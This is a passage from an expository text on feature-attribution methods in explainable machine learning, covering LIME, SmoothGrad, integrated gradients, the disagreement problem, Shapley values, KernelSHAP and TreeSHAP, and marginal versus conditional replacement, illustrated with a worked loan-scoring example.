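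Here 𝒢 is a set of simple models, such as all linear ones; 𝒵 is the neighbourhood, expressed as a distribution of noise ξ; and ℓ is the loss, which measures the mismatch between f and g. Some methods use the squared difference between the two models' scores as the loss, while others use the squared difference between the models' gradients with respect to ξ, known as gradient matching.

A linear model has the same gradient w everywhere, so gradient matching selects the w with the smallest average squared distance to the explained model's gradients at noisy copies of the input. This w is the average of those gradients, which is the SmoothGrad explanation. For integrated gradients with a baseline of zero, the noise is a single random number between 0 and 1 that multiplies the whole input. By the chain rule, the slopes to match are the partial derivatives times the feature values, and their average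 is the integrated gradient.

The table lists all eight methods and their results for the loan applicant. C-LIME is a variant of LIME that uses normally distributed noise and no bins. Occlusion sets one feature at a time to zero and records the drop in the score.

| Method | Altered copies | Loss | Income, savings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Normal noise added, with σ approaching 0 | Gradient matching | 0.5, 0.8 |
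| SmoothGrad | Normal noise added | Gradient matching | 0.5, 0.8 |
| C-LIME | Normal noise added | Squared error | 0.5, 0.8 |
| Gradient times input | Input multiplied by a number between a and 1, with a approaching 1 | Gradient matching | 0.40, 0.40 |
| Integrated gradients | Input multiplied by a number between 0 and 1 | Gradient matching | 0.20, 0.20 |
| Occlusion | One feature set to zero | Squared error | 0.40, 0.40 |
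| KernelSHAP | Random sets of features set to zero, with Shapley weights | Squared error | 0.20, 0.20 |
| LIME | Random sets of features set to zero, with more weight on closer copies | Squared error | 0.13, 0.13 (very wide kernel) |

C-LIME and SmoothGrad agree because, by Stein's lemma, the slope of the best linear fit under normal noise equals the average gradient. The lemma doesn't hold for models whose output jumps. For a tree that matches the lender's formula to within 0.001, SmoothGrad returns (0, 0), but C-LIME with σ = 0.05 would return weights within 0.02 of (0.5, 0.8).

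The framework leaves out some well-known methods, including Grad-CAM and Shrikumar and colleagues' DeepLIFT. It also describes LIME without the bins that the standard software uses. Han and colleagues argue that fitting a surrogate with on-off inputs to a model with continuous inputs is not true function approximation, because the two functions don't share a domain.

### The no-free-lunch theorem

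Let d(f, 𝒢) be the smallest worst-case loss over all inputs that any model in 𝒢 can achieve. Han and colleagues prove that if an explanation g* has a loss of at most ε throughout one neighbourhood, then its largest loss in some other neighbourhood is at least d(f, 𝒢).

To prove this, let the second neighbourhood be the straight line from x0 to the input where g* has its greatest loss. The largest loss on the line is then the largest loss that g* has anywhere. This is at least d(f, 𝒢), because no model in 𝒢 has a worst-case loss below d(f, 𝒢).

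For the lender's model, with absolute error as the loss, d can be worked out by hand. Any linear g satisfies g(0, 0) + g(1, 1) = g(1, 0) + g(0, 1). For the lender's formula, the left side is 1 and the right side is 0. The errors at the four corners must therefore add up to at least 1, so every linear explanation is wrong by at least 0.25 at some corner. The fit for the whole square achieves this minimum. The narrow fit, with weights (0.5, 0.8), does worse. It predicts a score of 0.40 for a person with no income and full savings, whose true score is 0. Near the applicant, the narrow fit is more accurate. If neither feature changes by more than 0.1, its error is at most 0.01, while the error of the fit for the whole square can reach 0.04.

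The theorem is weaker than its name suggests, because it does not imply that all methods are equally good or that each is the best somewhere. The second neighbourhood is constructed to contain the worst input, which may not resemble any real applicant, and the loss is guaranteed at only one point in it. The theorem also holds for weights picked at random. If the model is linear, d is zero and the theorem has no content.

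"The best explanation" has no meaning until someone specifies the inputs for which it should hold. Han and colleagues tested this on two datasets, one with 2,938 yearly records of countries and their life expectancy, and one with 9,871 applications for home-equity credit. For each dataset, they trained a linear or logistic model and three neural networks with 3, 5 and 8 hidden layers, and explained predictions for 100 random test inputs. They then altered the features that each explanation ranked as least important, which should hardly change the output if the explanation is good. When they set these features to zero, LIME, KernelSHAP, occlusion, integrated gradients and gradient times input did best. When they added normal noise instead, SmoothGrad and the plain gradient did best. Each group of methods did best on the kind of alteration it uses itself.

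### Why the methods disagree

Methods can disagree even without approximation error. Suppose the lender used the linear score 0.3 · x1 + 0.4 · x2. The gradient, SmoothGrad and C-LIME would return (0.3, 0.4), which ranks savings first. Gradient times input, integrated gradients from zero, occlusion and KernelSHAP would return (0.24, 0.20), which ranks income first. The first group measures sensitivities and the second measures contributions, as distinguished in the previous section. Han and colleagues found the same split in a second experiment, using a linear regression on the life-expectancy data. The first group recovered the regression's weights, while the second group, which here included LIME, recovered the weights multiplied by the input.

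They propose choosing a method by this kind of recovery, and for continuous features they recommend methods that add noise. This principle favours sensitivities by construction. The investor in the previous section wants to know where her capital came from, so she needs a contribution, and a method that passes the test would serve her badly. The recommendation is better justified for models that oscillate. If a score swings up and down with income but is the same at incomes of 0 and 0.8, a method that only switches income between these two values will show no effect.

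For nonlinear models, different neighbourhoods add to the disagreement, as the fits for the lender's square showed. Different settings within a single method also add to it. Two analysts could both run LIME on the refused applicant and report opposite signs for savings because one rounded her savings up.

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2024), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, measured how often explanation methods disagree. They first interviewed 25 data scientists at three American companies. 22 of them almost always used several methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often found that the results conflicted. All but one thought the raw numbers from different methods could not be compared. The data scientists counted two explanations as conflicting if the top features, their order or their signs differed, or if features of particular interest, such as salary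 and credit score, swapped places.

The researchers turned these answers into six measures. Feature agreement, for example, is the fraction of the top k features that two explanations share, and rank agreement also requires each shared feature to hold the same position. They compared six methods (LIME, KernelSHAP, gradient, gradient times input, integrated gradients and SmoothGrad) on models for criminal risk, credit, news articles and photographs. They used enough samples for the results of the methods that rely on random sampling to converge, so chance variation between runs explains little of what they found.

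On the criminal-risk data, with 4,937 defendants and seven features, the gradient agreed closely with SmoothGrad, and gradient times input agreed closely with integrated gradients. Methods from different groups disagreed strongly. The framework of Han and colleagues predicts this division. For a neural network, most of the 15 pairs of methods ranked the features in roughly opposite orders for at least some defendants.

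Disagreement was greater for the credit data, which has 20 features, and greater still for text. Among the top 11 words of a news item, most pairs of methods ranked fewer than 10% in the same position. For photographs, the result depended on what the methods scored. Krishna and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.90 between LIME and KernelSHAP, which scored large patches of the image, but only 0.001 between integrated gradients and SmoothGrad, which scored single pixels. Part of this pattern comes from the measures, since two rankings of many features are less likely to match position by position. The researchers report slightly less disagreement with more lenient versions of these measures.

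In a second study, 25 other participants from universities and companies looked at pairs of conflicting explanations and said which they would rely on. Of the reasons they gave, 33% were based on the method's theory or publication date, 32% on their own intuition about the case, and 23% on the belief that LIME and SHAP suit tabular data. Of the 14 participants who had met such conflicts in their own work, half used personal rules of thumb, 36% had no clear way to decide, and 14% proposed a measure such as fidelity. The first two groups, 12 people in total, make up the paper's headline figure of 86% who rely on ad hoc heuristics or are unsure.

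More recent work examines other sources of variation. Patel's November 2026 experiment kept the random forest fixed and rounded people's ages to a few values before the forest received them. This changed the forest's decision for at most 5.8% of the people. Under all six rounding schemes, KernelSHAP's attribution for age changed by 2.4 to 59 times its run-to-run variation, while the change in LIME's exceeded its own run-to-run variation under only two. The three most important features typically stayed the same, so a reader who looked only at those would usually have missed the change. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) keeps the explanation method fixed and examines how attributions differ between models of different types that make equivalent predictions.

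*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that explanation methods agree about them. This produces a different model, so it doesn't show which explanation of the original model to use. Measures of fidelity are a more direct way to choose, but they can also conflict. *DocXEval* (2026) compared how such measures rank explanation methods for models that read documents. Five of the measures produced similar rankings, and two correlated with none of the others. In experiments by Han and colleagues, the kind of alteration made to the inputs was enough to decide which method came out ahead, so agreement among the five measures would not show which method to choose if they all altered the inputs in the same way.

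## Shapley values as averages over slices through the point

If we start from no income and no savings and raise one feature at a time, the feature raised last gets credit for the applicant's whole score of 0.40. The Shapley value averages each feature's credit over the two orders, which gives each feature 0.20. Lloyd Shapley proposed it in 1953 to divide what a group of players earns together. To explain a model, we treat the features as the players and the score as their earnings.

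### Coalitions and marginal contributions

A coalition S is a set of features held at the applicant's values. Its value v(S) is the score we would expect if we knew only those features. Adding feature i to the coalition changes the expected score by v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S), the feature's marginal contribution to S.

Now put all d features in a random order and add them one at a time. The Shapley value of feature i is its average marginal contribution over all d! orders, the form in which *An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions* (2016) presents it. Many orders give the same marginal contribution. The features that come before i are exactly those in S in |S|! · (d − |S| − 1)! orders, because the features before i can come in any order and so can those after it. Grouping the orders by coalition gives the usual formula:

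φi = Σ [|S|! · (d − |S| − 1)! / d!] · [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)], summed over all coalitions S without i

With two features, the value for income is the simple average of what income adds when we know nothing else and what it adds when we already know savings. With d features, each coalition size gets a total weight of 1/d. In a model with ten features, only a tenth of the weight for income therefore goes to the comparison that leaves the applicant's other nine features unchanged.

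### What it means for a feature to be absent

The formula needs a value for every coalition, but a lender's model can't score an application with blanks. One early solution was to train a separate model on every subset of the features. Ten features would require 1,024 models, and the result would describe all of them instead of the one the lender uses.

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, kept the original model and averaged over the missing values. Their method is SHAP, short for Shapley additive explanations. They defined v(S) as the expected score given the features in S, then simplified the calculation by assuming that the features are independent. Under this simplification, now known as marginal replacement, the absent features take values from their own distribution, whatever the values of the features in S:

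v(S) = the average of f over inputs that take the features in S from x0 and the others from randomly drawn applicants

Günther and colleagues describe this version as widely used. It differs from Lundberg and Lee's definition when features are dependent, but the two agree here because income and savings are independent among the lender's applicants. The next section covers the problem of dependent features.

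| Coalition | Inputs averaged | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Neither feature | All applicants | 0.25 |
| Income | Income of 0.8, any savings | 0.40 |
| Savings | Savings of 0.5, any income | 0.25 |
| Both | The applicant herself | 0.40 |

Learning her income raises the expected score by 0.15, whether or not we already know her savings. Learning her savings changes nothing in either case. Income therefore gets 0.15 and savings get 0. (The earlier figures of 0.20 each came from setting absent features to zero.)

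The applicant's savings have a Shapley value of zero because they are exactly average, at 0.5. At any fixed income, the score is proportional to savings, so replacing her savings with those of random applicants doesn't change the average score. Yet the score is more sensitive to her savings (slope 0.8) than to her income (slope 0.5). If her savings were 0.6, their Shapley value would be 0.065 and her income's would be 0.165. A later section discusses what a reader can conclude from a zero.

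### The axioms

The usual argument for Shapley values is that no other division meets a short list of requirements. In *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026) list these as efficiency, symmetry, linearity and the null-player property.

Efficiency means that the Shapley values add up to the explained point's score minus the average score, here 0.40 − 0.25 = 0.15. The corresponding property for integrated gradients is completeness, which uses the baseline's score instead of the average.

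Symmetry requires two features to receive equal attributions if they make the same marginal contribution to every coalition. An applicant with 0.7 for both income and savings would get an attribution of 0.12 for each.

Linearity means that the attributions for the sum of two models are the sums of their attributions. We can therefore treat the ripple that tripled the applicant's gradient for income as a separate model added to the original. The ripple averages out almost completely, so it changes her income attribution by only about a millionth.

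A null player is a feature that changes no coalition's value, and it must get a Shapley value of zero. With marginal replacement, any feature the model ignores is a null player. But a Shapley value of zero doesn't imply that the model ignores the feature, since savings got zero in a model that relies on them.

Lundberg and Lee required consistency instead of symmetry and linearity. Consistency means that if a model changes so that a feature's marginal contributions all stay the same or grow, the feature's attribution must not fall. They showed that among explanations that add up one number per feature, only Shapley values satisfy their requirements, and concluded that the other methods of this type violate efficiency, consistency or both.

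This uniqueness holds only once the coalition values are fixed. Two analysts who fill in absent features differently can satisfy every axiom and still report different attributions. Sarpong and Commey say the choice of value function is often the most consequential modelling decision in these methods.

### A cross through the applicant

Two of the coalition values average the score along a line, one through everybody with an income of 0.8 and the other through everybody with savings of 0.5. The lines cross at the applicant. The rest of the square affects the explanation only through the average score of 0.25.

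With three features, the lines become planes, each holding one feature at the applicant's value. With d features, there are d such slices, and d − 1 features vary in each. Coalitions of two or more features correspond to smaller slices inside these. Shapley values with marginal replacement therefore depend only on the model's output at inputs that share at least one feature value with x0, and on its overall average output. If the features are continuous, almost no real applicant shares an exact value with her.

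The linear score 0.5 · x1 + 0.8 · x2 − 0.4 shows how much this leaves open. It agrees with the lender's formula everywhere on the cross and has the same average, so the applicant's Shapley values are 0.15 and 0 under both. Her gradient is also the same. But someone with an income of 0.4 and the highest possible savings would score 0.40 under the lender's formula and 0.60, enough to get the loan, under the linear one. A theorem by Günther and colleagues, covered in a later section, concerns the same problem in decision trees of unlimited complexity.

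In practice, software replaces the data distribution with a finite set of real inputs, called the background data. Each background applicant produces a set of hybrids. For example, an applicant with an income of 0.3 and savings of 0.9 contributes the hybrids (0.8, 0.9) and (0.3, 0.5), and their own inputs, (0.3, 0.9), are used in the overall average.

### KernelSHAP and TreeSHAP

The number of coalitions doubles with each added feature, so exact calculation soon becomes impractical. A simple alternative is to average the marginal contributions over a random sample of feature orders. Lundberg and Lee's KernelSHAP instead estimates all the attributions at once with a regression.

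As in LIME with on-off inputs, the regression uses only which features keep their original values. KernelSHAP fits a linear model to the coalition values and gives a coalition of k features the weight

(d − 1) / [C(d, k) · k · (d − k)], where C(d, k) is the number of coalitions of size k

The weight is infinite for the empty and full coalitions, so the linear model must match the average score and the applicant's own score exactly. With these weights and no penalty for complexity, the model's coefficients are the Shapley values.

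For example, the variant of the applicant with savings of 0.6 has a score of 0.48, so the two coefficients must add up to 0.23. Income alone raises the expected score by 0.15 and savings alone by 0.05, which leaves 0.03. The regression gives the two coalitions equal weight, so the squared error is smallest when each coefficient equals the feature's separate effect plus half the remainder. This again gives 0.165 for income and 0.065 for savings.

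These weights are very different from LIME's. With ten features, a copy that keeps only one of the applicant's values gets the same weight as a copy that keeps nine, and 70 times the weight of a copy that keeps five. LIME would give the most weight to the copies that keep nine.

For larger models, KernelSHAP fits the regression to a sample of coalitions. In the 2016 paper, this kind of regression estimated Shapley values much more accurately than sampling feature orders did for two decision trees, one using ten features and the other using 3 out of 100. KernelSHAP is still slow. Hwang and colleagues needed about 24 hours on one data-centre graphics processor to explain 9,000 credit predictions, with 1,024 coalitions and 100 background rows for each.

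TreeSHAP avoids the search through coalitions by using the structure of decision trees. By linearity, it can treat each leaf of each tree as a separate model. For one leaf and one background applicant, let a be the number of features tested on the way to the leaf that pass only with the explained applicant's values, and b the number that pass only with the background applicant's values. A hybrid reaches the leaf if it takes all the features of the first kind from the explained applicant and all those of the second kind from the background applicant. (If some feature fails with both sets of values, no hybrid reaches the leaf.) In a random order, the chance that a particular feature of the first kind completes its set before any of the second kind arrives is (a − 1)! · b! / (a + b)!. TreeSHAP adds this probability times the leaf's score to the feature's attribution. From the attribution of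 each feature of the second kind, it subtracts a! · (b − 1)! / (a + b)! times the leaf's score, for the orders in which that feature makes the leaf unreachable.

Adding these amounts over all leaves and trees and averaging over the background applicants gives the exact Shapley values for that background. Another version of TreeSHAP uses no background data and weights each branch by the share of training examples that went down it, so it can give different values.

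Unlike gradients, Shapley values work for decision trees. If a tree matches the lender's formula to within 0.001, its coalition values differ from the formula's by at most 0.001, so its attributions are within 0.002 of the formula's attributions of 0.15 and 0.

### Additive models and interactions

A model is additive if its score is a sum of separate functions, one per feature: f(x) = g1(x1) + ... + gd(xd). In this case, adding feature i to any coalition replaces the average of gi with its value for the applicant, and leaves all other terms alone. Every marginal contribution is the same, so the Shapley value is

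φi = gi(x0,i) − the average of gi

For a linear model, a feature's Shapley value is the feature's weight times the difference between its value at the explained point and its mean. Lundberg and Lee credit this result to Štrumbelj and Kononenko. With marginal replacement, it holds even if the features are dependent.

If two applicants' savings attributions differ by 0.08 in an additive model, the difference in their savings accounts for exactly 0.08 of the difference in their scores. A plot of many applicants' savings attributions against their savings traces the model's function for savings, shifted by a constant. A reader who knows that the model is additive can use the plot to predict how saving more would change an applicant's score.

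The lender's model isn't additive, so the same income can get different attributions. An income of 0.8 gets 0.15 if savings are 0.5, but 0.21 if savings are 0.9. In the second case, income alone adds 0.15 to the average score and savings alone add 0.20, but together they add 0.47. The extra 0.12 is the interaction:

interaction = v({1, 2}) − v({1}) − v({2}) + v(∅)

The Shapley value gives half of this to each feature, for totals of 0.21 and 0.26. More generally, it divides any joint effect of k features equally among them. An attribution doesn't show how much of it comes from joint effects. An income attribution of 0.15 could mean that income adds 0.15 by itself, or that it adds nothing by itself and 0.30 in combination with savings.

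Interaction indices report the joint part separately. For a pair of features in a larger model, the Shapley interaction index computes the same difference for each coalition of the other features and takes a weighted average. Ten features have 45 pairs, so the explanation becomes much longer.

An interaction index uses the same coalition values as the attributions, and therefore the same inputs. The index is zero for the refused applicant, even though the lender's formula is a pure product. Because her savings are average, the index misses the interaction, just as the attributions miss the effect of savings. The index is also zero for the linear lookalike, which has no interaction anywhere.

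### Repeated runs and background data

The standard software usually draws a small background sample, so the attributions vary from run to run. With 100 random applicants as background, the attribution to the refused applicant's savings would typically differ from its exact value of zero by about 0.02, and the attribution to her income would differ from 0.15 by a similar amount. Income would still rank first, but savings could appear to help or hurt her by chance.

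Hwang and colleagues call such differences explanation multiplicity and measured them on four datasets with five types of model. They kept the trained model fixed and explained each prediction five times, with new background samples of 100 rows. The table gives their KernelSHAP results for one type of neural network, a transformer for tabular data.

| Dataset | People whose top feature changed across five runs | Pairs of runs with different top features | Pairs of runs with different top-three sets |
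|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit | 8.1% | 4.4% | 28% |
| Diabetes | 11.4% | 5.9% | 30% |
| Give Me Some Credit | 67.7% | 42.9% | 49% |

The attributions changed little between runs, but many were so similar that small changes reordered them. High model confidence did not guarantee a stable ranking either. One German Credit applicant had a predicted probability of 0.94 of being a bad risk, but none of the 16 features ranked in the top three in more than three of the five runs. The number of existing credits ranked anywhere from second to eleventh.

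More background data reduced the disagreement. On Give Me Some Credit, increasing the sample from 100 to 1,600 rows reduced the share of changed top-three sets from 49% to 19%. On the diabetes data, using all 313 training rows removed the disagreement. On German Credit, some disagreement remained even with all the training data, because 16 features have 65,536 coalitions and KernelSHAP sampled only 1,024. The researchers could not fully control this sampling, so they do not attribute all the variation to the background data.

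Another common remedy is to summarise the data by a few representative points, using k-means clustering. This made repeated runs agree much better with each other, but their results differed from those for the full training data. For a decision tree on Give Me Some Credit, the top three features differed in 89% of comparisons, against 6% with random samples. Hwang and colleagues recommend reporting a range of attributions and ranks over several runs.

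Repeating the runs can show how much sampling noise there is, but not whether the background population suits the question. Suppose the lender compares the refused applicant only with the people it approved. Their average score is 0.66, so the attributions must now add up to −0.26. Her savings get −0.25 and her income −0.01. Savings account for nearly all of her shortfall in this comparison but had no role in the comparison with all applicants, even though both results are exact.

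### The logic-based criticism

Marques-Silva and Huang (2024), in *Explainability is Not a Game*, object to SHAP even when the calculation is exact. They define an explanation logically as a minimal set of features that guarantees the prediction, whatever values the other features take. A feature is relevant if it belongs to at least one such set, and irrelevant otherwise. They argue that an irrelevant feature should not appear more important than a relevant one.

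Their example is a small decision tree that predicts how many extracurricular activities a student does. It predicts one activity for every honours student. Among the others, it predicts seven for arts students from urban homes, four for the remaining arts students, and none for everyone else. The explained student is an honours student in science from an urban home. Her honours status alone guarantees a prediction of one activity, so it is the only relevant feature. Yet honours status gets a Shapley value of 0, while her urban home gets 0.08 and her field of study −0.5.

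Honours status gets a value of zero because the changes it makes to the expected number cancel out in the weighted average. Learning that she is an honours student lowers the expected number from 1.42 to 1 if we know nothing else about her, but raises it from 0.5 to 1 if we already know that she studies science. If the predictions for arts students outside the honours programme change from seven and four to three and two, the value for honours status becomes 0.28, the largest of the three, even though the predictions for honours students stay the same.

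The refused loan applicant is a similar case. If we exclude the highest possible income, her savings of 0.5 guarantee a refusal at any income, whereas her income alone does not guarantee either decision. Savings are therefore relevant and income is irrelevant, but SHAP gives savings 0 and income 0.15.

Part of this mismatch arises because SHAP explained the score, whereas the logical definition concerns the label. If we apply SHAP to the label instead, counting a refusal as 1 and an approval as 0, savings get 0.26 and income gets −0.11. Savings now come first, as the critics would want, but income still has a nonzero value because a high income makes refusal less likely for someone whose savings we don't know.

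Marques-Silva and Huang checked all non-constant functions of four yes-or-no features and found that in more than 99% of them, some irrelevant feature had a nonzero Shapley value. None showed the complete reversal of the student example, in which every relevant feature gets zero and every irrelevant one does not. Huang and Marques-Silva (2023), in *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability*, proved that irrelevant features can outrank relevant ones in functions with any number of yes-or-no features. *SHAP scores fail pervasively even when Lipschitz succeeds* (2024) concedes that the early examples could have been unusual and that they treated classes as numbers, then extends the criticism to models with numerical outputs. Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026), in *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, give a continuous example, so the problem can occur without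 jumps in the output.

Another reply is that SHAP is useful in practice. Létoffé and his co-authors quote a 2025 defence by He and Shaposhnik, who point to SHAP's "demonstrated effectiveness" and its role in discoveries published in leading journals. The critics answer that popularity doesn't make a method rigorous, and that researchers should reassess the main conclusions drawn with SHAP. The defence doesn't refute the critics' examples, but those examples don't show that any particular discovery was wrong.

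The disagreement is mostly about what an attribution means. Lundberg and Lee describe SHAP values as explaining how to get from the average prediction to the current one. By that description, the student's zero is correct, because learning her honours status did not, on average, change the expected prediction. The critics rely on another reading from the early literature, in which zero means that a feature has no influence on the prediction. Their examples refute this second reading, and so does the example of the applicant's savings.

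In *On Correcting SHAP Scores*, the critics Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2024) now trace the problem to the value function rather than the Shapley formula. They have since proposed a replacement that sets v(S) to 1 if fixing the features in S guarantees the prediction, and to 0 otherwise. With this value function, a feature gets a Shapley value of zero exactly when it is irrelevant. The student's honours status gets 1 and her other features get 0.

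Their software for computing these values, nuSHAP, often ranks features differently from SHAP. On 11 datasets, Létoffé and his co-authors compared each method's top five features using an overlap score from 0 to 1 that gives most weight to the highest ranks. The overlap averaged 0.84 for a dataset of iris flowers, which has only four features, but 0.00 for images of handwritten digits. They summarise the results as "essentially no correlation", which fits the larger datasets better than the smallest ones.

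A guarantee is also hard to check, because it covers every possible value of the other features. For complex models, nuSHAP checks it only on a sample of inputs, so an exception outside the sample can go unnoticed. A single exception can change the result. At the highest possible income, which almost nobody has, an applicant with savings of 0.5 scores exactly 0.5 and gets the loan. Once we include this case, savings alone no longer guarantee a refusal. Only savings and income together do, so the corrected values for the refused applicant change from 0 for income and 1 for savings to 0.5 for each.

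## Inputs unlike any data: two ways to fill in missing features

In the lender's example, income and savings are independent, so combining one applicant's income with another's savings gives a plausible person. But most real features depend on each other. If a lender records age and years of employment, a Shapley calculation may combine one applicant's age of 22 with another's 30 years of work and use the model's score for that combination.

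In the variant from the section on gradients, every applicant's savings equal their income, and both features are still spread uniformly from 0 to 1. All real applicants lie on the diagonal of the square, so every hybrid of two different applicants lies off it. The explained applicant now has 0.8 for both features and a score of 0.64, which is enough for a loan.

As before, data on real applicants cannot distinguish x1 · x2 from x1², or from x1 · x2 + 10 · (x1 − x2), because the added term is zero whenever income equals savings. For a hybrid with an income of 0.8 and savings of 0.3, the three formulas return 0.24, 0.64 and 5.24. A trained model's output for such a hybrid is an extrapolation that depends on the type of model and on chance details of training, and no applicant's outcome will ever show that it is wrong.

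Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020) describe the general case in *Shapley explainability on the data manifold*. If a few hidden variables determine many features, the features satisfy equations such as x1 − x2 = 0. Adding the left side of any such equation to a model changes the model's formula but none of its outputs on real data.

### Marginal and conditional replacement

Marginal replacement, the method used in the previous section, fills in the absent features from randomly drawn applicants. Features taken from the same applicant keep their dependence on each other, so the method breaks only their link with the features in the coalition S. Conditional replacement keeps this link, because it averages only over applicants who share the explained applicant's values for the features in S:

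v(S) = the average of f(X), given that X_S = x_S

With either method, the average score of all applicants is 1/3 and the full coalition has a value of 0.64. Under marginal replacement, each feature alone has a value of 0.8 · 0.5 = 0.40 for the model x1 · x2. Each feature therefore adds 0.067 if it comes first and 0.24 if it comes second, for an average of 0.153. For the model x1², income alone has a value of 0.64 and savings add nothing, so income gets 0.64 − 1/3 = 0.307 and savings get 0.

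Under conditional replacement, the value of either feature determines the other. Whichever is added first raises the expected score from 1/3 to 0.64, and the second adds nothing. Each feature gets 0.153, whichever formula the lender uses.

| Model | Marginal: income, savings | Conditional: income, savings |
|---|---|---|
| x1 · x2 | 0.153, 0.153 | 0.153, 0.153 |
| x1² | 0.307, 0 | 0.153, 0.153 |
| x1 · x2 + 10 · (x1 − x2) | 3.153, −2.847 | 0.153, 0.153 |

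In the conditional column, savings has a nonzero attribution even though the formula doesn't contain it. In the marginal column, the third model's attributions are about 3 and −3, although its score lies between 0 and 1 for every real applicant.

### The case for marginal replacement

Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with conditional averages and used marginal averages as an approximation. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, argue that SHAP should be defined with marginal averages instead.

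Their first premise is that the explanation concerns a computer program. They distinguish an applicant's true income from the number in the program's income field. True income may influence savings, or a third factor may influence both, but only the numbers in the fields determine the output.

The second premise is that an input's effect is what happens when someone sets it and leaves the other inputs alone. If we observe that an applicant's income is 0.8, we learn that her savings are 0.8 too. But typing 0.8 into the income field does not alter the savings field. The other inputs should therefore keep their usual distribution, which is marginal replacement. (This is why many papers call it "interventional" and the conditional version "observational".)

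They also hold that a feature the program ignores should get an attribution of zero. In their example, two yes-or-no features are always equal, and the program returns the first. Conditional replacement gives the second feature an attribution of 0.25 or −0.25, depending on its value, while marginal replacement gives it zero.

This does not violate the null-player axiom, which Shapley values always satisfy. Janzing and colleagues point out that the axiom applies to the coalition values, not to the program. With conditional replacement, learning the second feature's value changes the expected output, so the feature is not a null player. The axioms therefore cannot settle the dispute.

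The paper's experiments don't settle the question either. They use linear models and define the correct attribution as a feature's weight times its distance from the mean. Marginal replacement came closer to this standard on both simulated data and smartphone sensor measurements. But for a linear model, marginal replacement computes exactly this quantity, so someone who rejects the method has no reason to accept the test.

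### The case for respecting dependence

*Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent* (Aas, Jullum and Løland, 2019) instead takes a coalition's value to be the best estimate of the score for someone who knows only the features in that coalition. The conditional average is the estimate with the smallest expected squared error. Someone who knows that the applicant's income is 0.8 and that savings always equal income should expect the model x1 · x2 to give a score of 0.64. Marginal replacement gives 0.40 because it ignores the link between income and savings.

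In their simulations with normally distributed features and a linear model, KernelSHAP was less accurate than all their alternatives once the correlation between features exceeded 0.05. Accuracy was measured as closeness to the conditional values, so these experiments also assume that the conditional values are the correct ones. They do show that the two methods can differ greatly even for simple models.

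The difference can be just as large on real data. Aas and colleagues explained a model that predicts mortgage default from 28 summaries of a customer's account activity. Because many of these summaries were strongly correlated, they summed the attributions within twelve groups of related features. For one customer, the group that raised the predicted risk most under their method lowered it most under KernelSHAP.

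Frye and colleagues object to marginal replacement because it evaluates the model on inputs unlike its training data, where the model is "potentially wildly misbehaved". In one of their tests, 20 features are noisy readings of the same hidden yes-or-no variable, except in the 1% of cases that are outliers, where the first five features are noisy readings of the opposite value. They trained a detector that identified the outliers perfectly, and counted an explanation as correct if it gave those five features the five largest attributions.

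A quarter of the marginal explanations were wrong when there was little noise, and two thirds were wrong at the highest noise level. Conditional explanations were wrong much less often. Marginal replacement does worse because combining features from two normal cases can produce an outlier, if the hidden variable was "yes" in one case and "no" in the other. Marginal replacement therefore compares each outlier with many artificial ones.

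In a second experiment, on discrimination, Frye and colleagues trained a neural network to predict from census data whether a person earns more than $50,000, then trained it further with a penalty on any response to the person's sex. The new network made the same prediction as the original for 98.5% of people, presumably because other features reveal much of the same information. Its average marginal attribution for sex was zero, but the conditional attributions were similar for both networks.

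The zero is correct for the sex field, which the second network had learned to ignore. It would still mislead a regulator who wanted to know whether predictions differed between men and women. The conditional values are more useful for the regulator's question, but they cannot show whether a model uses a particular field, because they are the same for any two models that agree on all real inputs.

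### Explaining the model or the data

Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) conclude in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* that the right method depends on the purpose of the explanation. Marginal replacement is "true to the model" and suits someone who wants to know what a particular program does, while conditional replacement is "true to the data" and suits someone who uses the model to study relationships in the world.

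Their example of the first kind is a model of loan defaults. They ranked each applicant's features by Shapley value, then set them to their averages one at a time, starting with the highest-ranked. The predicted risk of default fell much faster with the marginal ranking. This test changes some inputs while keeping the others fixed, as marginal replacement does, so the result nearly follows from the definitions. The result is relevant to an applicant only if she can change one feature without affecting the others.

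The second example uses measurements of gene activity from patients with leukaemia. Chen and colleagues simulated the response to a drug as the summed activity of 40 genes chosen at random from 1,000, plus noise, and fitted a linear model with a penalty that sets most weights to zero. Such a model tends to keep one gene from a correlated group and drop the rest, so a gene that affects the response can get a weight of zero. Conditional values spread credit across the group, and they recovered more of the 40 genes than marginal values did.

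But with a different penalty, which spreads weight over correlated genes, marginal values did about as well. Fitting that model took seconds, while preparing the conditional calculation took six hours. A researcher who can choose the model may therefore not need conditional values, but this doesn't help a customer who wants to understand a bank's existing model.

When correlated features share credit, an attribution also depends on which features the analyst lists. Chen and colleagues fitted a linear model that predicts five-year mortality from four features, including waist circumference but not body mass index. When they added body mass index to the explanation, it received conditional credit and the other features received less. They suggest that this can help detect bias, because a model can depend on a sensitive feature through correlated ones. They add that simpler tools, such as correlation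 analysis, can also find such proxies.

*Explaining the Model and Feature Dependencies by Decomposition of the Shapley Value* (2023) proposes combining the two kinds of value by splitting the attribution into parts. For the applicant and the formula x1², the marginal values are 0.307 for income and 0 for savings. Moving 0.153 from income to savings, entirely because the two features are dependent, gives the conditional values. Seeing both parts lets a reader tell that the formula ignores savings, even though savings predict the score.

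### Estimating conditional values

Marginal values need only a sample of background applicants. Conditional values need the distribution of the absent features given every possible coalition, which is rarely known. Aas and colleagues estimated it in several ways. One method assumes that the features are jointly normal. Another gives more weight to training examples closer to the explained point, measuring distance only on the features in the coalition.

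The weighted version still builds hybrids, but mostly from similar applicants, so the hybrids lie close to real data. If the weights fall off very slowly, every applicant counts equally and the method becomes KernelSHAP. The weighted version works poorly for large coalitions, because few applicants resemble the explained one in many respects. The researchers therefore used it for coalitions of up to three features and the normal distribution for larger ones.

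Regression avoids hybrid inputs. The conditional average is the best prediction of the model's score from the features in the coalition, so an analyst can run the model on real inputs and train a second model to predict its scores from those features alone. The most accurate version trains a separate model for each coalition, which takes a long time.

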